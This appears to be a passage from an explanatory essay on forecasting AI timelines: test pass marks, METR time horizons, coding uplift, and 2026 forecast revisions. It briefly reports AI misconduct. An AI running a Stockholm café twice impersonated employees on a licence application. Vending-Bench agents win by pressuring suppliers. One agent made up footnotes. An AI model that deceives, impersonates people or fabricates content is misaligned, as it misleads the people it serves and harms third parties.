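Newman's example of a trivial pass is a book from 1984, *The Policeman's Beard Is Half Constructed*, by a program called Racter. It would have passed a test for the first book by a computer, although its stories and poems were mostly nonsense and readers were interested only because a computer wrote them. Similarly, an AI could make its first unsupervised contribution to a software project by correcting a spelling mistake in the documentation. The maintainer might well accept the change, but it would not show whether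 the AI can program.

These passes are possible because a "first" needs only one success, and the AI's makers can choose the easiest case. Newman proposes requiring a percentage of real work instead. A tester draws a random sample of open requests from many software projects, gives them all to an AI, and counts how many of its changes the maintainers accept. Spelling fixes can't raise the score much unless most of the requests are about spelling. The tester can set the pass mark at any percentage, but an AI can't reach 100% because some maintainers accept no changes from strangers.

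Newman also saw a flaw in this. Once AI can handle a certain kind of request, people will use it to clear those requests, leaving harder ones. Suppose 60 of 100 open requests are easy and 40 are hard, and AI completes 80% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones, for a score of 52%. A year later it completes 95% of the easy ones and 25% of the hard ones, but only 20 of the 100 requests then open are easy. Its score drops to 39%, although it has improved at both kinds.

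One solution is to collect new requests each year and give them to both the new model and last year's best model. The difference between their scores then shows the improvement, however hard the requests have become. This is better than reusing today's requests, which would keep the difficulty fixed, because their solutions might get into later models' training data and the maintainers can't be kept the same.

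OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents succeed at real internal work. Between March and October, their success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The rate also varied a lot with the kind of work, with agents succeeding at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code for running and serving models.

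These rates are far below what benchmarks suggest. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* puts the 80% time horizon on companies' own work at about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting in the AI's favour for unclear tasks and faulty tools. Benchmark-based estimates are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. Naam also argues that OpenAI's in-house horizon grew much more slowly than forecasts implied. The gap between the two sets of estimates is strong evidence that AI will reach a given pass mark on tidy tasks well before it reaches the same mark on real work. The slow growth is weaker evidence, since researchers may give agents harder work as the agents improve.

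### One mark, several marks or a score

A single pass mark is good for a bet because both sides know exactly who won, but it hides how close the AI came. A 50% mark on OpenAI's two-to-four-hour tasks would have shown a fail in both March and October, although the success rate had doubled.

A ladder of several marks on the same task loses less. The firm owner could use all three of her bookkeeping marks at once, if any AI that meets a harder mark also meets the easier ones:

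| Highest mark met | If short | If long | Her new probability of short timelines |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 50% | 9% |
| At most ten corrections | 15% | 30% | 33% |
| No corrections | 40% | 18% | 69% |
| No corrections at any of ten firms | 40% | 2% | 95% |

The ladder gives 0.36 bits of expected information, compared with 0.28 for the best single mark, and she can plan a different action for each rung. She might hire fewer trainees after the first and stop hiring after the last. A lower rung, such as "useful after a day of editing", might also have shown some progress on METR's task of designing evaluations, which every model failed.

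A continuous score keeps even more detail, and a forecaster can fit a trend to it, as METR does with time horizons. But she still needs a pass mark on that trend to decide when to act.

She also needs a rule for handling uncertainty. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) quotes a METR researcher calling the measurement of Claude Opus 4.6 "extremely noisy". The central estimate of 12 hours would pass a mark of 8 hours, but the bottom of the uncertainty interval, about 5 hours, wouldn't. If she waits for the bottom of the interval to pass, she gets fewer false alarms but less lead time.

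The tasks must also stay the same. When METR enlarged its task collection, that change alone would have moved GPT-5 from failing a three-hour pass mark to meeting it.

### Who decides

Anthropic's own pass mark is the point at which its AI speeds up research enough to make two years of progress in one. In August 2026 the company said its models hadn't reached it. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports that METR examined the company's data and estimated that the overall speed-up by October was about 2 times, with a range of 1.3 to 3. METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI. Counting only that part gives about 1.8 years of progress in one, just below the mark.

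thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR as saying it looked as though Anthropic had already crossed the line. In Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to tell exactly how much. Outsiders can't settle the question without the evidence that Anthropic removed from METR's report.

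Companies often control what a judge can see and publish. OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff had to approve METR's post about GPT-5.6 Sol. METR says that this review didn't change its conclusions, but that OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusions about risk that relied on private information. A forecaster should prefer a test that outsiders can run on a public model.

### A written specification

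The test below is for someone forecasting when AI will be able to replace a company's programmers. It uses Newman's percentage of real work, but compares the AI with human contractors, so that broken requests and fussy maintainers lower both scores.

OpenAI's figures give a rough basis for the pass mark. On four-to-eight-hour tasks, the log-odds of success rose by 1.28 in seven months. At that pace, the success rate would rise from 35% in October 2026 to about 87% in December 2027. At half the pace, it would reach 66%. A mark of 75% falls between the two. Outside projects may be harder or easier than OpenAI's own work, so the organisers should run a small pilot first and move the mark if necessary. With 200 requests, chance can shift an acceptance rate near 50% by about seven points either way, so the organisers should treat a result close to the mark as unclear.

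| Part | Rule |
|---|---|
| Task source | A random draw picks 200 requests that users made to 50 named open-source projects in autumn 2027. Each needs four to eight hours of a contractor's time, and two programmers confirm beforehand that it is possible. |
| Mark | Maintainers accept the AI's changes at least 75% as often as they accept contractors' changes for the same requests. The organisers also record whether the AI reaches 25%, 50% and 90%. |
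| Attempts | The AI submits one change per request. It can test and revise its work first, but nobody helps it or chooses between versions. |
| Tools | Any AI on public sale can enter, with its maker's own harness. |
| Budget | The AI can spend up to $400 and 24 hours on each request. |
| Conduct | If the AI cheats or goes outside the systems it has permission to use, that request counts as a failure. The organisers publish the number of these failures. |
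| Comparison | The best public model of December 2026 attempts the same requests. |
| Check date | 31 December 2027 |
| Who decides | Three maintainers with no ties to an AI company vote on each change without knowing who wrote it. The organisers publish the result whatever it is, and no AI company reviews it first. |

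## From a passed test to a forecast date

Suppose an AI passes the programming test specified above at the end of 2027. The forecaster still doesn't know when AI will be able to replace a company's programmers. The test used requests that users had already written down, each requiring a day's work or less, while programmers also decide what to build and maintain it for years. To get a date, she has to estimate the lead time between an AI passing the test and an AI being able to do the job. She can list what the test leaves out and allow time for each item, or extend a measured trend until it reaches the level the job requires.

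### Adding up what the test leaves out

Lifland and Jurkovic (2025), in *Timelines Forecast*, took the first approach for the AI 2027 scenario and called it "benchmarks and gaps". They forecast when a company would have a *superhuman coder*, an AI agent that could do coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. With 5% of its computing power, the company could run 30 times as many copies of the agent as it has research engineers.

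Lifland and Jurkovic started from RE-Bench, a set of research-engineering tasks such as making AI training code run faster. The median person scored 0.66 after eight hours, and the best AI in early 2025 scored about 0.6. They counted the benchmark as saturated at a score of 1.5, roughly what they thought the best human would average. A logistic curve fitted to past record scores reached that level sometime in 2026.

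Next they listed what such an AI might still be unable to do. Each milestone includes the ones before it, so AI has to cross the gaps in order, and the times needed to cross them can be added. The table gives median estimates in months, including those of two professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch.

| Gap | What AI must also manage | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
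| Time horizon | Projects that take a person about a month, with clear instructions and automatic tests | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Complexity | Files totalling over 500,000 lines of code | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Feedback | No tests provided, and only a vague description of the goal | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Parallel projects | Several projects that have to work together | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Specialization | The exact projects that AI companies work on | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
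| Cost and speed | The numbers and speed in the definition | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything else | Gaps not on the list | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
| Sum of medians | | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

The sums are not yet forecasts. Each estimate has a long upper tail, so several gaps together will usually take longer than the sum of their medians. For example, Lifland's 80% interval for the feedback gap runs from 0.8 to 45 months, and the lognormal curve he used has a median of 6 months but a mean of about 21.

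AI's help with research makes the forecast date earlier. The table counts months of progress at the 2024 pace, but Lifland guessed that a superhuman coder would make algorithms improve 8.5 times as fast. The simulation combined these estimates and gave a median of December 2028 for Lifland, 2027 for Jurkovic and 2032 for FutureSearch.

### Objections and revisions

In *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027*, FutureSearch accepted the saturation date but argued that an AI that saturates RE-Bench might be very far from a superhuman coder inside a company. The largest disagreement in the table is over feedback. RE-Bench lets a test-taker check its score at any time, and AI agents did so 25 to 37 times an hour, while human experts did so 3.4 times. An engineer at a company usually has no score to check, so FutureSearch's estimate of 18 months looks more reasonable than 3 months.

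A commenter in *Comments on AI 2027* objected to the whole method, arguing that people are bad at guessing which abilities a job requires and so discover more gaps once AI has crossed the ones they listed. The reply was that earlier tests had more obviously been far from superhuman coding, although people did once think chess would require general intelligence. The "anything else" row allows for this problem, but it is a guess. Another critic found that the RE-Bench forecast didn't fit the time-horizon forecast, and the forecasters agreed that RE-Bench perhaps shouldn't be in the model.

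Lifland revised the model in May 2025, and his median moved from December 2028 to March 2030. The largest change was a better treatment of diminishing returns to research, which moved the median by about eight months. In December 2025 the team disclosed a bug in how the code calculated AI's help with research. In their example, AI's help should have made progress 1.87 times as fast halfway to the target, but the code made it 3.06 times as fast. The bug had moved the median by about nine months.

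These corrections moved the forecast date by more than most test results would, though no AI had done anything new. Lifland had partly allowed for such mistakes. His overall forecast in April 2025 was 2030, later than his model's, and he now thinks 2030 looks more right.

### Extending a trend to the required level

A forecaster who extends a trend needs a scale that runs from today's AI to the target event. In 2023 the AI researcher Richard Ngo proposed one based on time. A system is a *t-AGI* if, on most cognitive tasks, it beats most human experts who have time t to do them. A one-minute AGI could answer questions about a short text, a one-hour AGI could do most tasks in white-collar jobs, and a one-month AGI could supervise large projects. A one-year AGI could do basically everything, because people can almost always divide longer projects into parts.

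METR's time horizon uses the same idea but is a much weaker standard. It is the length of the tasks, mostly in software, that a model has a 50% chance of completing, so a model with a 16-hour horizon is not a 16-hour AGI.

Forecasters now most often pair the horizon with a target event called the *automated coder*. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines this as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. This target is somewhat easier to reach than the superhuman coder.

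The number of doublings still needed is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of the required horizon to today's. The table starts from 16 hours, the time horizon that METR published for Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026.

| Required horizon | Doublings | If each takes four months | If each takes seven months |
|---|---|---|---|
| One work-month (167 hours) | 3.4 | 14 months (mid-2027) | 24 months (May 2028) |
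| One work-year (2,000 hours) | 7.0 | 28 months (September 2028) | 49 months (June 2030) |
| Three work-years (6,000 hours) | 8.6 | 34 months (March 2029) | 60 months (May 2031) |
| Ten work-years (20,000 hours) | 10.3 | 41 months (October 2029) | 72 months (May 2032) |

These dates are for 50% success. If the job requires 80%, the starting point is about three hours, which adds 10 months at the faster pace and 17 at the slower one.

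Forecasters disagree about which row to use. For a superhuman coder, Jurkovic's median requirement was six weeks of work and Lifland's was ten years, with an 80% interval from one month to 1,200 years. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, cut his requirement for an automated coder from three years to one. That removes 1.6 doublings, which brings the date forward by 6 months at the faster pace or 11 at the slower one.

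The doubling time may also change. People who expect it to shrink argue that the step from one-month tasks to two-month tasks is smaller than the step from one day to two, because anyone who can plan a month's work has most of the skills to plan two. Lifland and Jurkovic modelled this by making each doubling take 10% less time than the one before. If the first takes d months, n doublings take

d × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / 0.1 months.

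If the first doubling takes four months, AI reaches a one-year horizon in 28 months at a constant doubling time, 21 months if each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, and 38 months if each takes 10% more. With shrinking doubling times, even an unlimited number of doublings takes no more than 40 months in total, so the projected horizon becomes infinite in September 2029. The choice of row then matters much less, because a ten-year horizon comes only six months after a one-year horizon.

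An AI that could do anything a person can, however long the person would need, would have an infinite horizon. For this reason, Thomas Kwa, who led METR's original study, accepts that the trend will probably have to speed up at some point. But he points out that there is little data on how sharply it will do so, and that changing this parameter alone can move the AI Futures Project's date for an automated coder anywhere between 2028 and 2050. A member of the project replied that a constant doubling time gave 2035 with his other settings. No test that AI could take this year would tell us much about the parameter, because it describes horizons of months and years, which no system has reached.

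### Extending the speed-up instead

In August 2026 the same forecasters partly moved away from horizons. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) says it is unclear which horizon an automated coder needs, or whether any finite one would be enough. The forecasters now give most weight to *coding uplift*, which is how many times as fast AI makes software engineers at AI companies. An uplift of 1 means no help, so they assume that uplift minus 1 doubles at a steady rate:

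months left = doubling time × log₂((required uplift − 1) / (uplift now − 1))

Kokotajlo's median estimates are an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of five months and a required uplift of 20. The formula gives 21 months, or about May 2028.

The forecast's weakest input is its estimate of today's uplift. Anthropic's staff estimated uplift at 4 on average in an April survey, which would bring the date forward to September 2027. A METR study found 1.04 to 1.2, although METR thinks this is too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Starting from 1.2 gives May 2029, and starting from 1.04 gives spring 2030. A good measurement of how much AI speeds up programmers would therefore improve this forecast more than another record on a coding test.

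The third method uses revenue. The leading AI company's revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on Epoch AI's capability index, so the forecasters extend that relationship and guess how much a company with an automated coder would earn. Revenue is easy to observe, but it also depends on prices and on how much computing power the company uses to serve customers.

Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave him basically the same date, which made him slightly more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because he chose the parameters for all three. The forecasters tried not to look at the results while choosing parameters, but they acknowledge that their existing views may have subconsciously biased them.

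### Do long tasks stand for the job?

The extrapolation is useful only if progress on the measure tracks progress toward the target event. Epoch AI argues that time horizons depend heavily on the kind of task. A similar calculation for chess would have given computers horizons of hours or days in the early 1990s, but nobody could have used that result to predict when computers would be able to run an office.

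According to Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026), AI time horizons on tasks that require seeing and clicking on a screen are 40 to 100 times shorter than METR's headline figures, but grow at about the same rate of two doublings a year. A factor of 40 to 100 is 5.3 to 6.6 doublings, so these skills are roughly three years behind. If a job needs both coding and screen work, a forecaster who uses only METR's coding trend will put the date about three years too early.

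Jobs also bundle tasks. AI can write a good email in seconds, but to answer a job offer it has to know whether the recipient wants the job and what is in her calendar. Giving it that information may mean recording meetings and changing how an office works, and a test that supplies all the context does not measure that work.

Adam Scholl, a critic of METR's graph, raises a deeper objection, that the time a task takes people may not indicate how hard it is for AI at all. Shovelling gravel for a week takes longer than thinking of a new idea in the bath, but it isn't intellectually harder. He also argues that the tasks researchers can score automatically differ in crucial ways from inventing new science. If so, METR's trend could continue for years without AI getting much closer to the abilities that matter most.

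Defenders reply that a trend can be useful before anyone can explain it. Kwa and colleagues at METR also checked whether the trend holds for untidy tasks, by scoring their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as having to coordinate with others in real time. AI did worse on the messier tasks, but it improved at a similar rate on the messier and tidier halves. This is decent evidence that the trend isn't confined to the tidiest problems. But the average task scored only 3.2 and none scored above 8, while writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. The check therefore doesn't cover the kind of work Scholl is worried about.

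### Test scores and real work

A more direct way to check a test is to give AI the job's actual tasks. OpenAI's GDPval comes close, using tasks written by experienced people in 44 professions. *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (Wiblin, 2026) reports that the best models beat the professionals about 40% of the time in September 2025. By July 2026, graders preferred the human's answer to Claude Fable 5's less than 5% of the time. The later graders were AI models rather than people, so the gain may be exaggerated. Even a perfect score would only cover tasks that somebody had already defined clearly.

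In February 2026, a researcher at Epoch AI tried to get AI to do three pieces of his organisation's work and spent 30 to 60 minutes on each.

| Task | What happened | Chance of success by the end of 2026 | Even odds by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuild an interactive website for an economic model with over forty parameters | The site worked, but many of its predictions were badly wrong | 10% | Late 2027 |
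| Write a newsletter article from supplied data, with two rounds of comments | It had so many small errors that he would rather have started again | 5% | Late 2028 or early 2029 |
| Move a finished article from Google Docs to two websites | One agent couldn't copy and paste the text, and another made up the footnotes | 10% | Mid-2028 |

He found the article easier than the website, but he expects AI to take longer to succeed at the article because nobody can score good writing automatically. The study is very small, with three tasks and one judge, and better models have come out since. Still, it counts against Ngo's 2023 prediction that by the end of 2025 AI would beat any human at any computer task a typical office worker can do in ten minutes.

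Epoch AI's researcher thinks AI will probably manage all three tasks in 2029, but he doesn't expect to lose his job then. The tasks he chose aren't the hardest parts of his job, and once AI can do them, he will spend his time on others. For example, if AI writes better interview questions than he does, the difficult part becomes asking good follow-ups during the interview. This is the same objection the commenter raised about undiscovered gaps, and it suggests that people who say a job is "just" a list of tasks will forecast its automation too early.

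The same pattern appeared when Kirgis and colleagues gave agents unpublished research questions, and when software maintainers reviewed AI-written changes. In both cases, the AI could do the part a computer can check but had trouble with the part that needs a person's approval.

The company Andon Labs has put AI in charge of two real businesses. In Stockholm, the AI hired two baristas and arranged electricity for a café. The café sold $10,378 of coffee and pastries, but its bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000 in two months. The AI also ordered 120 eggs, although the café can't cook them, and twice impersonated employees while applying for an alcohol licence. The balance of the other business, a shop in San Francisco, fell from $94,000 to $64,000 in about three months. Most new cafés fail under human managers too, so the losses alone prove little. The odd decisions are better evidence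 of what the AI lacks. Wiblin says a profit would change his views a lot.

Simulated businesses give a clearer trend. In Vending-Bench 2, an AI starts with $500 and runs a vending machine. In the past year, the best models' final balance has risen from about $1,000 to about $10,000. The test's designers think a good human player would make over $60,000, which AI would reach in about nine months if the balance kept growing tenfold a year. But the best strategy is to talk suppliers into almost giving away their stock, which a real shop can't rely on, so a record score would not mean that AI could run the café.

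All of these results show AI doing worse at messy work than at tidy work. They don't show whether the gap is closing, because nobody has a scale that covers both. If AI improves as fast at messy work as at tidy work, a forecaster can add a fixed delay to the tidy trend, as with the three years for screen work. If it improves more slowly at messy work, the delay gets longer every year, and a forecast based on the tidy trend could be off by a decade.

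### How forecasters moved in 2026

Kokotajlo's median forecast for the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in the first months of 2026, and Lifland's moved by a similar amount. One reason was METR's revised set of time-horizon tasks. By August their forecasts had moved only slightly earlier, even though new models kept setting records.

They also compared real events with the AI 2027 scenario and estimated that progress was 70% to 90% as fast as in the scenario. To turn a pace into a date, a forecaster divides the time an event takes in the scenario by the pace, so an event due 21 months after publication would take 28 months at 75% of the scenario's pace. Kokotajlo calculates that an automated coder would arrive in mid-2027 at 75%, and in early 2028 at 60%. This assumes that the rest of the scenario will be as accurate as the part already checked, which included some clearly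 wrong forecasts, such as that China would merge its AI projects by mid-2026.

Brendan Halstead, the third forecaster, thought the model was overconfident and lowered its 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 to 60%. One result made him expect it sooner, though. This was a preliminary finding that Claude Opus 5 matched human experts at judging which research ideas would work, on tasks with checkable answers. All three forecasts assume that AI advances as fast as technically possible, so anyone who expects governments or companies to slow it down would forecast later dates.

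Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, moved his forecast about one year earlier. In January he thought fully automated AI research would begin to be plausible in 2029 or 2030, and by July he said 2028. He cited useful AI agents arriving sooner than he expected, AI companies' rapidly growing revenue, and Anthropic's reports that AI was speeding up its research. He had also believed that running AI on longer tasks was becoming uneconomic, but Redwood Research found that it still cost only about 3% as much as paying a person.

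Some famous results hardly changed Wiblin's forecast. METR's time horizon kept doubling every four months, which was impressive but what he had expected. He found AI's disproof of the unit distance conjecture ambiguous, since he already assumed AI would become superhuman at maths. AI's poor performance at running businesses made him expect AGI later. Claude Mythos Preview at first seemed to show that progress had doubled in speed, because it made six months' progress in three on Anthropic's own index. Over the next two months progress returned to its old rate, and Wiblin now thinks the jump came mainly from training a much larger model.

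The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano wrote in March that the world was around the 90th percentile of his 2021 timelines, and that there were no longer strong quantitative indicators against transformative AI coming soon. For years, forecasters could point to simple tests that AI failed and conclude that transformative AI was far away. AI now passes most of those tests, which removes a reason to expect long timelines but doesn't show that short ones are right.

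Forecasters on Metaculus moved much less over the whole year. Their median date for weakly general AI ended the year only a month earlier than it started, after moving later in between. Wiblin also thinks a slower path lasting until the mid-2030s is still quite possible. Training on tasks with checkable answers may not help much with other work, and a shortage of computer chips might still hold back a company that automated its researchers.

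Much of this disagreement is about what a passed test leads to. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review from the research organisation RAND, say that working out which observable milestones correspond to which capability thresholds is still "an important direction for future work". They suggest some triggers for rethinking long timelines, such as AI completing software projects of several weeks on its own, or automating more than half of AI research. But they warn against responding automatically to any of them, because people dispute what a milestone means even as AI reaches it. (Language models drafted most of the review's text, and researchers directed and checked it.)

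Sarma and colleagues recommend holding regular forecasting tournaments on AI milestones 6 to 24 months away and recording whose forecasts are right. In an experiment that ran from 2021 to 2023, professional forecasters kept underestimating AI's scores on a maths test, while machine-learning researchers improved in the second year. A similar record for lead times would be harder to build, because forecasters would have to write down how long after passing each test they expect AI to do the corresponding job, then wait for AI to pass the test and do the job.
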